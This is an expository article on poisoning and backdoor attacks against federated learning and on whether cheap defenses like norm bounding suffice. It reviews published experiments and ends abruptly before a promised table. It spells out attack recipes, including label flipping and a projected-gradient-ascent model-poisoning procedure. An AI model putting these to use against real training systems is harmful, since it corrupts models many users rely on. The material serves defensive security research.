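# How well cheap defenses protect federated learning against realistic attackers

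## How federated learning works and how it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server keeps the shared model and sends copies to the participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre. They conceded that clients would still have to place some trust in the server. The server also has to trust clients, whose data and training it cannot see, and a saboteur can exploit that trust.

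### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several dozen researchers, divides each round into five steps. First, the server picks n of its N clients. On phones, it typically considers only devices that are charging, idle and on free wi-fi. The chosen clients then download the current model. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the model's errors. The client's update is the difference between the model it received and the model it has after training. The server collects these updates and combines them using an aggregation rule. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model and starts the next round.

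In McMahan and colleagues' method, federated averaging, the aggregation rule is an average that gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{d_k}{d}\,\Delta_k$$

Here θ_t is the shared model at round t, Δ_k is the update from client k, d_k is the number of training examples on that client, d is the total across the n clients in the round, and η is the server's step size. The original method in effect sets η to 1.

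Suppose a model has only two parameters, currently (1.00, 2.00), and three clients report.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.04, −0.02) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.0) | (0.06, 0.00) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (−0.06, 0.18) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | (0.04, 0.16) |

The new model is (1.04, 2.16). Now let client A, which has the least data of the three, send (−40, 20) instead. The weighted total becomes (−4.00, 2.18) and the model lands at (−3.00, 4.18), far from anything the other two clients wanted. Nothing in a plain average limits how far one participant can drag the result. (Norm bounding, the cheapest of the proposed remedies, would shrink A's update before averaging, because its length of about 45 is some hundred times that of an honest one.)

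McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points and found that their average was a bad model. When both networks started from the same point, the average had a lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same shared model. Letting clients train more locally before sending an update also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient each time.

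Users do not see the model while it is in training. Avent and colleagues report that before a launch, engineers usually test the finished model by hand, compare it with the old one on some devices, and release it in stages. These checks would probably catch a model that an attacker had wrecked, but they are much less likely to catch a loss of two or three points of accuracy, or misbehaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

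### Federations of phones and federations of organisations

A cross-device federation has thousands to billions of clients, which are phones or similar devices, and each round uses a small sample of them. Avent and colleagues report that a round typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices and that training typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Any given device will probably take part at most once.

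The best-documented example is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty small language models that suggest the next word or rank candidate words. Each model had an estimated population of 0.8 to 16.6 million devices and a target of 6,500 reports a round. If the roughly 4.2 million devices for Spanish in Spain took strict turns, each could take part at most once every 647 rounds or so. The shortest gap in practice was 313 rounds, which would allow a single phone only about ten turns in 3,000 rounds. However, a timer on the phone enforces the gap, so the limit is less reliable for hijacked phones than for honest ones.

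Those figures describe Gboard in 2023. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since put a successor system into production. It uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code they are running, and its server-side schedule no longer depends on when phones are free. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) had already identified this hardware as a likely next step. Most research on poisoning still assumes the older arrangement, in which phones train and the server averages.

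A cross-silo federation joins organisations such as banks or hospitals. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts the usual number of clients at no more than a hundred, and normally all of them take part in every round. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, uses federated learning to predict credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), the review that made the case for cheap defenses. One hostile hospital among twenty of equal size supplies 5% of the average in every round, far more than the negligible share of one hostile phone among ten million.

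### Why clients' data differ

Clients' data violates the common statistical assumption that every sample comes from the same distribution. Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. People write the same word with different strokes. Photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. A parked car looks different under snow, and two users may finish the same sentence with different words. Some clients also hold far more data than others. The available data also varies with the time of day, since phones tend to charge at night and the server therefore receives updates from different longitudes at different hours.

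An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, so a server that rejects unusual updates will reject some honest ones too. An attacker can also make a malicious update hard to spot because honest updates already vary. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of 217 papers, that differences between clients' data make both poisoning and privacy attacks worse.

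Few researchers have access to millions of real phones, so most divide a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. They commonly use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random ways of dividing a whole into shares. For each client, the experimenter draws a set of shares, say 70% cats, 25% trucks and 5% frogs, and assigns images to match. The concentration parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explains that all clients get the same mixture as α approaches infinity, while each client holds a single class as α approaches zero.

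They tried eight values of α on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, giving 500 images to each of 100 clients. With five clients a round and one local pass over the data, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% as the clients' data grew more different, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data. Accuracy stayed above 75% when the server used momentum, which carries over part of its movement from earlier rounds.

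*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) still uses the method, with α = 0.5 representing severe differences. But the same α can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, while the 2026 experiments give each class the full α, so with ten classes the later 0.5 corresponds to an α of 5 in the earlier work. The method varies only which classes a client holds and leaves out the other differences on Avent and colleagues' list, such as handwriting or personal taste. How well it matches real federations was an open question when they wrote.

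### What attackers want and what they control

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defense just because they use different threat models.

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs for everyone. A rival company might want this, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the victim may never notice, because it has no independent way of knowing how good the model could have been. A targeted attack makes the model fail only on particular inputs or classes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. The feature may be a mark that the attacker adds, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, or something that already occurs in the world. In an example that Avent and colleagues retell, the model learns to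 label every green car a bird. Many authors use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, and the categories can overlap because a backdoor whose feature occurs in every input is an untargeted attack.

Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control. In data poisoning, the client's software runs as intended and the attacker corrupts only the training data. The simplest version flips labels. When the labels are the digits 0 to 9, one common method replaces each label y with 9 − y, so the model learns to read a 3 as a 6. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can send any update, such as the (−40, 20) above.

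Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning for two reasons. First, an attacker who writes updates directly can send ones that honest training on bad data could not produce. Second, an attacker who controls the software sees the current model each time the server selects the client, and can adjust the attack as training goes on. Someone who only feeds bad data to a phone normally can't see the model being trained. But breaking into a device costs more than feeding it bad data, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect data poisoners to reach more clients.

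It also matters whether the attacker uses compromised or fake clients. A compromised client belongs to a genuine user, but an attacker has taken it over or corrupted its data. A fake client is one the attacker has created and registered, perhaps along with thousands of others. Using fake clients this way is called a Sybil attack. Avent and colleagues suspect that fake clients are harder to spot in federated learning than elsewhere, because the server cannot look at their data.

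The attacker may also be the server. A malicious server could corrupt the model outright, but most of the concern is about what it can read. McMahan and colleagues gave the early example of a simple text model with one parameter for each word in the vocabulary. The non-zero entries in a phone's gradient for that model show exactly which words its owner typed. A server can exploit this while following the protocol exactly, and cryptographers call such a server "honest but curious".

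### Two measures of harm

Researchers score untargeted attacks by attack impact, the number of percentage points by which the attack lowers the model's accuracy. If a model would have reached 85% and reaches 80% under attack, the impact is 5 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy reached during training for both figures. This suits an operator who deploys the best version of the model from training, but the measured impact can be close to zero even if accuracy peaks early and then collapses under attack.

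Attack impact is almost useless for measuring backdoors, since a good backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. A defense that scores very well on attack impact may not have been tested against a backdoor at all. Backdoors are measured by the attack success rate, the share of backdoored inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. If the attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 images and the model gives the chosen wrong answer for 900, the rate is 90%, regardless of how the model classifies clean images. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore report both success rate and clean accuracy in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

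### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a defense against a server that tries to inspect individual clients' updates. In a common design, clients add cryptographic masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. The server can then recover the total but can infer nothing about any single update beyond what the total reveals.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one client from the finished model. The usual recipe clips each update to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only by one client's records, and any set S of possible results,

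$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta,$$

with smaller ε and δ meaning stronger privacy.

Clipping updates for privacy also helps defend against poisoning, because it is the same operation as norm bounding. A system like the 2023 Gboard, which already clipped every update, therefore had this defense without adding anything. Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot pick out a suspicious one. In the two Gboard models that Xu and colleagues trained with secure aggregation, the phones did the clipping themselves, and an attacker who controls a phone's software can try to skip that step.

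### Cheap for whom, and safe against whom

Researchers disagree about which defenses count as cheap. The obvious measure is computing time on the server. But a defense may also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking, require extra memory or data from clients, or force the operator to give up secure aggregation, and it can do well on one of these measures while doing badly on another.

They disagree more sharply about whom the defense has to stop. Shejwalkar and colleagues want to test defenses against attackers that a production system could plausibly face, and they assume that the operator has already kept fake accounts out. One reason to prepare for the worst instead is that, as Avent and colleagues note, a defense that stops an attacker who sees the model and can send any update also stops one who can only poison data. But they add that this standard may be too strict for data poisoning,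 where a more tailored defense might do better. Whether cheap defenses are enough therefore depends on how many clients the attacker controls, what the attacker wants, and whether the federation consists of ten million phones or twenty hospitals.

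## The cheap defenses and what they cost

A defense that takes the server little time can still lower accuracy, use more memory on clients or require extra data. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared common aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, unevenly divided data and no attacker. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. A rule that lets clients vote only on whether each parameter should rise or fall adds little work for the server but reached just 35.1%. Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%. An ensemble method with a mathematical guarantee reached 74.2% and needed far more memory on each client. Cronus, which combines clients' predictions instead of their parameters, needs a public dataset for those predictions.

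Norm bounding, a little random noise and a cap on each client's data avoid most of these drawbacks, at least when the server can see individual updates.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding shrinks any update that is longer than a limit τ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

Here ‖Δ_k‖ is the update's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server then averages the results as usual.

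Suppose a round has 50 clients of equal weight. The 49 honest clients send updates of length 1, and one attacker sends an update of length 100. Without a limit on length, the attacker moves the average by 100/50 = 2, more than all the honest clients could together. With a limit of τ = 1, the attacker moves it by 1/50 = 0.02. In general, m attackers among n clients can move the average by at most mτ/n.

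The attacker's 0.02 matters more when the honest clients disagree. If the 49 honest updates all point the same way, they move the average by 0.98, and the attacker has little effect. If they are all at right angles to one another, they move it by only 0.14, and the attacker's share is no longer trivial. Norm bounding also ignores direction, so an attacker can send an update of the maximum permitted length in the most harmful direction. Shejwalkar and colleagues built their strongest attack against norm bounding this way. They trained the model to make its errors larger, then rescaled the resulting update to length τ.

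The server could also discard long updates instead of clipping them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, pointed out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows the limit τ, since that attacker will always stay just inside it. They assumed such an attacker in their tests, so the operator doesn't need to keep τ secret.

### Choosing the limit

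The limit should be close to the length of an honest update, which varies with the model, the training settings and the data. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues found in *RoFL* (2021) that a limit of 0.1 on a similar digit task, or 1.0 on CIFAR-10, slowed training unnecessarily because honest clients had to shrink their updates so much.

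A fixed limit also becomes looser during training, because honest updates get shorter as the model settles. If they shrink from 1 to 0.25 while τ stays at 1, an attacker can send an update four times as long as an honest one. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set τ to 1.5 times the median length in each round, which gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 for digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10, without slowing training. A single attacker can shift a mean by any amount by reporting an enormous length, but a median stays reliable as long as fewer than half the clients lie. Lycklama and colleagues warned against using the median itself as the limit, since half the updates would exceed it, but *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets each round's limit to the median length from the round before.

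The server can also adjust the limit without learning anyone's exact update length. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), the operator picks a target quantile, such as 0.5, and each client sends one extra bit indicating whether its update fits within the current limit. The server lowers the limit if more than half fit and raises it if fewer do. It adds noise to the count because even these bits reveal something about the clients.

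Attackers can lie about their bit, and how much this helps them depends on the target. With a target of 0.5 and 5% of clients lying, the limit settles between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of honest lengths, which is harmless. With a target of 0.9, slightly more than 10% of clients could make the limit rise forever by always reporting that their updates don't fit. A lower target is safer against attackers but shrinks more honest updates.

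Xu and colleagues, on Google's keyboard team, simplified this by using the one-bit method to estimate the median length and then fixing the limit at 5. When they let the limit keep adapting on the German next-word model, training made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. In a private system the noise grows with the limit, so a limit that starts too high can add too much noise for the model to learn. They avoided this on other runs by starting with a low limit.

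### What a low limit does to unusual clients

Norm bounding shrinks an honest client's large update just as it shrinks an attacker's. For example, ten honest clients might train a model with a single parameter, with nine sending updates of +1 and the tenth sending −9. The average is zero, so the model already balances the ten clients and should not change. A limit of 1 cuts the tenth update to −1, which raises the average to +0.8 and moves the model towards the nine and away from the tenth. Setting the limit at 1.5 times the median norm barely helps, since the average is still +0.75.

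Adaptive limits can make the bias from clipping permanent. A rule that clips at a fixed quantile shrinks the same share of updates however well training is going, and it may shrink the updates from clients with unusual data every time. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) constructs an example in which this bias never goes away. Changing the quantile over time can control the bias, but with differential privacy a higher quantile also adds more noise.

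Norm bounding could give a few clients with rare data a noticeably worse model without changing average accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, it reached the same 86.6% as plain averaging, but that figure is an average over all test images.

### Adding a little noise

Sun and colleagues also tried adding a small random number to every parameter after clipping. They called this "weak" differential privacy because it follows the same two steps as standard differential privacy, with much less noise. They used a clipping limit of 5 and noise of 0.025. They call 0.025 the variance in the text but the standard deviation in a figure, so the typical size of the noise was either 0.16 or 0.025, a sixfold difference for anyone trying to copy the method. They chose enough noise to limit the attacks in their experiments and said they had no general recipe for choosing the amount.

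Adding noise takes little computation, because the server draws only one random number per parameter per round, however many clients take part. The server can add the noise to the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. Sun and colleagues found that the noise did little harm to overall accuracy.

The noise that Sun and colleagues add to stop attacks does not give users a meaningful guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy measures privacy loss with ε, which depends on how large the noise is compared with the most that one client can contribute. It grows with every round of training. Gaussian noise of any size gives some finite ε, but the protection weakens exponentially as ε rises. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely, while at ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, which is too loose to protect much. Sun and colleagues did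 not choose their noise to reach a particular ε. Before telling users that the finished model hides their data, an operator who copies them would have to calculate ε, and would probably have to add enough noise to noticeably reduce accuracy.

### Capping each client's data

A data poisoner can make a client's update more harmful by giving the client more bad data to train on. Shejwalkar and colleagues did this by pooling the data of all the compromised clients, flipping the labels and adding slightly altered copies. The more poisoned data they used, the longer the update became and the worse the model performed. Honest clients in their handwriting experiment had about 20 images each, while a poisoned client could have 20,000.

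The remedy is to cap the number of examples the client's software trains on. The cap also limits the client's weight in federated averaging. If 49 honest clients have 20 examples each and a poisoner has 20,000, the poisoner gets 95% of the weight. A cap of 100 examples reduces that to 9%, and a cap of 20 reduces it to 2%.

A cap on the number of training examples per device works against a data poisoner because the device still runs the operator's software, which enforces the cap. A model poisoner has replaced that software, so it can ignore the cap, send an update based on no data and claim to have trained on a million examples. The server can protect itself against the false claim by limiting each client's weight or by weighting all clients equally, but it then needs norm bounding to deal with the update itself.

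The cap prevents honest clients with a lot of data from using all of it. On phones the loss may be small, because a phone can process only a limited number of examples in a short round anyway. A hospital may lose much more, but it can also inspect the records it collects and remove a suspiciously large contribution, which nobody can do for data that never leaves a phone.

### Counting the operations

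Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the more sophisticated aggregation rules take too much computation for production systems, where a round may include 5,000 clients. The table below works this out for a model with a million parameters. It includes trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates that lie closest to the others. The counts keep only the largest term, with n for clients and d for parameters. (Shejwalkar and colleagues list averaging and norm bounding as O(d), which leaves out the number of clients.)

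| Rule | Operations | For n = 5,000 and d = 1,000,000 | Compared with averaging | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | nd | 5 billion | 1× | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 2nd | 10 billion | 2× | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | nd log₂ n | 61 billion | 12× | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | n²d | 25 trillion | 5,000× | 86.2% |

Norm bounding goes through each update twice, once to measure its norm and once to add it to the total. Multi-Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients.

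A server that performs 100 billion of these operations a second would finish averaging in 0.05 seconds, norm bounding in 0.1 and trimmed mean in 0.6. Multi-Krum would take about four minutes, which is a serious delay when a round lasts a minute or two, but a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion a second would cut that to 2.5 seconds. For a model of this size, computing time is therefore a weak reason to reject Multi-Krum and an even weaker one to reject trimmed mean.

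Memory and secrecy are better reasons to choose averaging or norm bounding over trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. With averaging or norm bounding, the server can process each update as it arrives and then delete it, so it needs to store only a running total of about 4 megabytes. Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum compare clients' updates with one another. The obvious implementation stores all 5,000 updates at once, which takes about 20 gigabytes. It also requires the server to be able to read individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

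### Checking lengths the server cannot see

Norm bounding has a milder version of the same problem. Under secure aggregation, clients clip their own updates, so a model poisoner can skip the clipping. The server needs a way to check an update's length without seeing the update.

Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about a secret number without revealing it. The client first sends a commitment to each entry of its update. A commitment hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. RoFL's commitments can also be added together, so the server can still obtain the sum of all updates. The client then attaches a range proof, which shows that each hidden entry lies within the permitted range. Finally, it commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than τ². If a proof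 fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

Each entry needs its own check, in addition to the check on the sum of squares, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at some large number, like the hours on a clock. A cheater could exploit this by submitting a large entry whose square appears small. If numbers wrapped around at 101, for example, an entry of 45 would have a square of 2,025, which would appear as 5.

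All these proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to produce them, and a client with two took 514 seconds. The client had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the update alone, which Lycklama and colleagues compare to a few minutes of compressed HD video. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds to check each client, so a single machine would need about 26 hours per round to check 5,000 clients. An operator can spread the work over many machines, but the same check takes a fraction of a second when the server can see the updates.

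Two methods reduce the overhead of the proofs. The first trains the model in a smaller random subspace, so each proof covers fewer numbers. The second checks only a random sample of entries, which the server picks after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of a malicious update's entries break the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them is less than 1 in 100 million. The table shows the results for 48 clients and a CIFAR-10 network of 273,000 parameters.

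| Check added to secure aggregation | Seconds per round | Upload compared with secure aggregation alone | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1× | 86% |
| Length of the full update | 2,250 (extrapolated) | 36× | 85% |
| Length of a compressed update | 208 | 5× | 82% |
| Size of a random sample of entries | 131 | 24× | 85% |

Sampling is the fastest option, but it enforces a weaker rule. It limits each entry separately, so an update with 273,000 entries, all at the limit B, can have a total length of about 520B. Sampling can't enforce a limit on total length because a single unchecked entry could make the sum wrap around. The overhead also depends on how long ordinary training takes. On a text model with 818,000 parameters that was already slow to train, sampling made each round only 1.3 times as long.

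Later systems are faster. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), developed mostly at Google, reports less than 80 seconds of computation per client for 250,000 parameters, roughly half of RoFL's time, though on different hardware. In both RoFL and the basic version of ACORN, a malicious client can force the server to abandon the round, so an attacker who can't corrupt the model could still stall it. A more robust version of ACORN avoids this but needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cuts this to three exchanges but requires about 1.6 times the client computation. It reports computing a sum up to 8.9 times faster, with settings that assume at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

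The problem gets much easier if the operator can use more than one server. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) checks the length of an update that the client has split into secret shares. It adds only a few percent to communication for large updates, where earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32. But the shares protect privacy only if the servers holding them don't collude. Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

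For the single-server version, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) replaces the separate range proof for each entry with one proof about the whole vector, which should reduce communication and the work of checking. The trusted hardware that Google now uses may offer an alternative, since code inside a sealed processor could in principle clip each unencrypted update without showing it to the operator.

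### What federated learning platforms provide

Anyone who sets up a federation will probably start from existing software, so it matters which defenses that software includes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Their table lists defenses against poisoning for only three: Krum for IBM FL, and both Krum and Bulyan, a related rule, for Alibaba's FedScope and for Flower. It lists none for the other eleven, which include Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the published defenses, the computation they require and the extra infrastructure that some of them need.

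The three platforms that do offer protection thus offer defenses with greater drawbacks. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, accuracy without an attack was 46.9% with Krum and 81.1% with Bulyan. Both defenses need a server that can read every update.

But the survey probably understates how widely norm bounding is available. Chen and colleagues list differential privacy, which usually includes clipping, in a separate privacy column for 12 of the 14 platforms. Sun and colleagues published research code for clipping and weak noise in TensorFlow Federated in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only rule that real applications used, but Gboard's clipping shows this was no longer true by 2023. When norm bounding comes with differential privacy, however, the operator probably chose the limit to suit the privacy noise, and it may be far looser than a defense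 against attackers requires.

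## The case that cheap defenses are enough

Shejwalkar and colleagues presented their review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose keyboard is their main example of a target. They argue that untargeted attacks deserve the most concern, that only two kinds of attacker could plausibly mount them against a real federation of phones, and that both kinds would control a tiny share of the clients. At those shares, the best attacks they could build reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point once the server limited the length of each update. More complicated aggregation rules did no better, so operators have little reason to accept their drawbacks.

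They also claim, more boldly, that cross-device federated learning is "highly robust in practice" even with no defense. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for norm bounding.

### From eight kinds of attacker to two

Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out backdoors and other targeted attacks for four reasons. An untargeted attack affects every user and nearly every input. A drop of a few points in accuracy is hard to notice, whereas they think an operator can find a backdoor by probing the model's neurons. Untargeted attacks are also harder to carry out, and earlier researchers had not tested them under production conditions.

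An attack is more worrying if it affects many users or is hard to detect, but if anything less worrying if it is hard to carry out. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federation with state-of-the-art defenses, while untargeted label flipping has no effect even on an undefended one. Their conclusion about cheap defenses therefore covers only untargeted attacks.

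For a given attack goal, "Back to the Drawing Board" classifies attackers by access, knowledge and timing. An attacker controls either the client's software or only its data, either sees the shared model or doesn't, and either attacks once before training starts or keeps adapting during training. These options give eight threat models, of which the paper rejects six.

| Access | Sees the model? | Timing | Verdict |
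|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No | Once | Impossible, because the software receives the model |
| Software | No | Repeated | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Software | Yes | Once | Unlikely, because this attacker could do more damage by adapting |
| Software | Yes | Repeated | **Realistic** |
| Data only | No | Once | **Realistic** |
| Data only | No | Repeated | Unlikely, because the attacker has nothing to adapt to |
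| Data only | Yes | Once | Unlikely, because anyone who can see the model can also send bad updates |
| Data only | Yes | Repeated | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The case that cheap defenses are enough narrows the realistic threats to two: one-off data poisoning by an attacker who can't see the model, and repeated model poisoning by one who can. It assumes that the data poisoner controls at most 0.1% of clients and the model poisoner at most 0.01%, because hijacking phones in bulk is expensive.

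The argument is weakest where it rules out data poisoners who can see the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues reason that an attacker would need to break into many phones to see the model in most rounds, and would then use those phones for model poisoning. But someone could break into a few phones to watch the model and use what they learn to choose bad data for many others. This attacker would have the knowledge of a model poisoner and the reach of a data poisoner, and fits neither of the two categories that Shejwalkar and colleagues kept. Norm bounding would still limit the length of each update, so the omission matters less for norm bounding than for plain averaging.

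Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that repeats the study, argues that a data poisoner can't learn about the model a phone is training by querying the released one, because the two are different. This argument holds within a single training run but is less convincing when an operator trains a new version every few months, since the attacker can see how the last attempt turned out.

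### Two attacks meant to be fair to the attacker

A feeble attack makes any defense look good, so Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to improve on existing ones. Both of their attacks aim to move the server's result as far as possible from what honest clients would have produced:

$$\max_{\Delta'} \; \lVert \Delta_{\text{honest}} - \Delta_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert$$

Here Δ′ is the malicious update, Δ_honest is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, and Δ_poisoned is the aggregation rule's output when the malicious updates are included. The attacker estimates Δ_honest from the genuine data on the compromised devices.

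For data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues considered computing the most damaging examples directly but chose to flip labels instead. Earlier researchers had needed ten days to compute 240 such examples against a very simple model, and the result was no better than flipping labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues used two methods. The static method replaces each label by a fixed rule. The dynamic method trains a stand-in for the shared model and gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. Neither method was better on every dataset, and they reported the more damaging one where appropriate. The dynamic method was less effective when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture for the stand-in.

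They then tuned the amount of bad data to each defense. Against averaging, norm bounding and trimmed mean, more bad data made the attack stronger. Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the rest, rejected most of the poisoned updates once a client trained on slightly more than 24 bad examples, the average number of examples an honest client holds. It accepted most of them when the client used about ten. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker therefore tried amounts between half and three times the honest average and kept whichever worked best.

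They call the model poisoner's method projected gradient ascent, and it works as follows:

1. Take the current shared model and train it to make larger errors on genuine data, either by reversing the honest gradient or by training on wrong labels.
2. Subtract the original model to get a malicious update.
3. Rescale the update to the average length of the honest updates the attacker knows, or to the server's limit if the server uses norm bounding.
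4. Try a range of larger scaling factors and keep the one that does the most damage without the defense rejecting the update.

Every compromised client in the round sends the same update. Under norm bounding, the attacker doesn't need to search for the best update length in the last step, because it is always the limit. Plain averaging has no limit, and Shejwalkar suggests multiplying the update by a number like 10²⁰.

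### The experiments

Production datasets are private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations with three public datasets, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Purchase. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 writers, and each Purchase record has 600 yes-or-no features. To make the FEMNIST federation larger, the researchers divided each writer's data among ten clients.

| Dataset | Classes | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Accuracy with no attack |
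|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% |
| Purchase | 100 | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 81.2% |

They tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean against their own attacks and several older ones. At the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point under any of the three rules on any dataset. They report in the results section that this held with 1% of clients compromised, but in the introduction they claim it only for "most" settings. Attacks on norm bounding became effective at around 10%, but the more elaborate rules were also vulnerable at that share. Trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

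A patient attacker might do more damage over a longer period, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, ten times the share they consider realistic for model poisoning. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and was unaffected with the more sophisticated Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. This seems to conflict with their statement that sophisticated rules do not outperform simpler ones at any share of compromised clients, since the sophisticated rules apparently did better over this long run. A loss of up to 5 points would matter a lot to a company that, like Shejwalkar and colleagues, counts a 4-point loss as serious.

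In the long runs, Shejwalkar and colleagues used the strongest attack they had found against each rule. For norm bounding, the defense they recommend, that was an older attack on both datasets rather than their own projected gradient ascent, according to the legend in Shejwalkar's dissertation. This should partly reassure readers who worry that the team built weak attacks to make norm bounding look good.

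Several other choices made the tests harder for the defender. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and its limit on update length. Honest FEMNIST clients had about 20 examples each, although Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 50 to 1,000 typical, and honest updates are generally worse when clients have less data. The paper describes a fixed limit, but its training schedule for FEMNIST cuts the step size to about 8% of its starting value by round 500. If honest updates shrank in proportion, an attacker at the limit could by then send updates about twelve times as long as honest ones.

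However, they did not test a language model, even though next-word prediction is the use they mention most often. Words vary far more in frequency than digits do, and a model might lose the ability to predict rare ones long before its average accuracy fell by a point.

### Why a bounded attacker did so little

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the result. Suppose that a share p of clients is malicious, the server samples n clients a round for T rounds, and all clients have equal weight. The attacker will on average send pnT updates. Norm bounding limits each one's push to τ/n, so the combined push is at most

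$$pnT \cdot \frac{\tau}{n} = pT\tau$$

on average. The number of clients per round cancels out. For comparison, a single round in which all clients send updates of length τ in the same direction moves the model by τ. The table applies this to FEMNIST.

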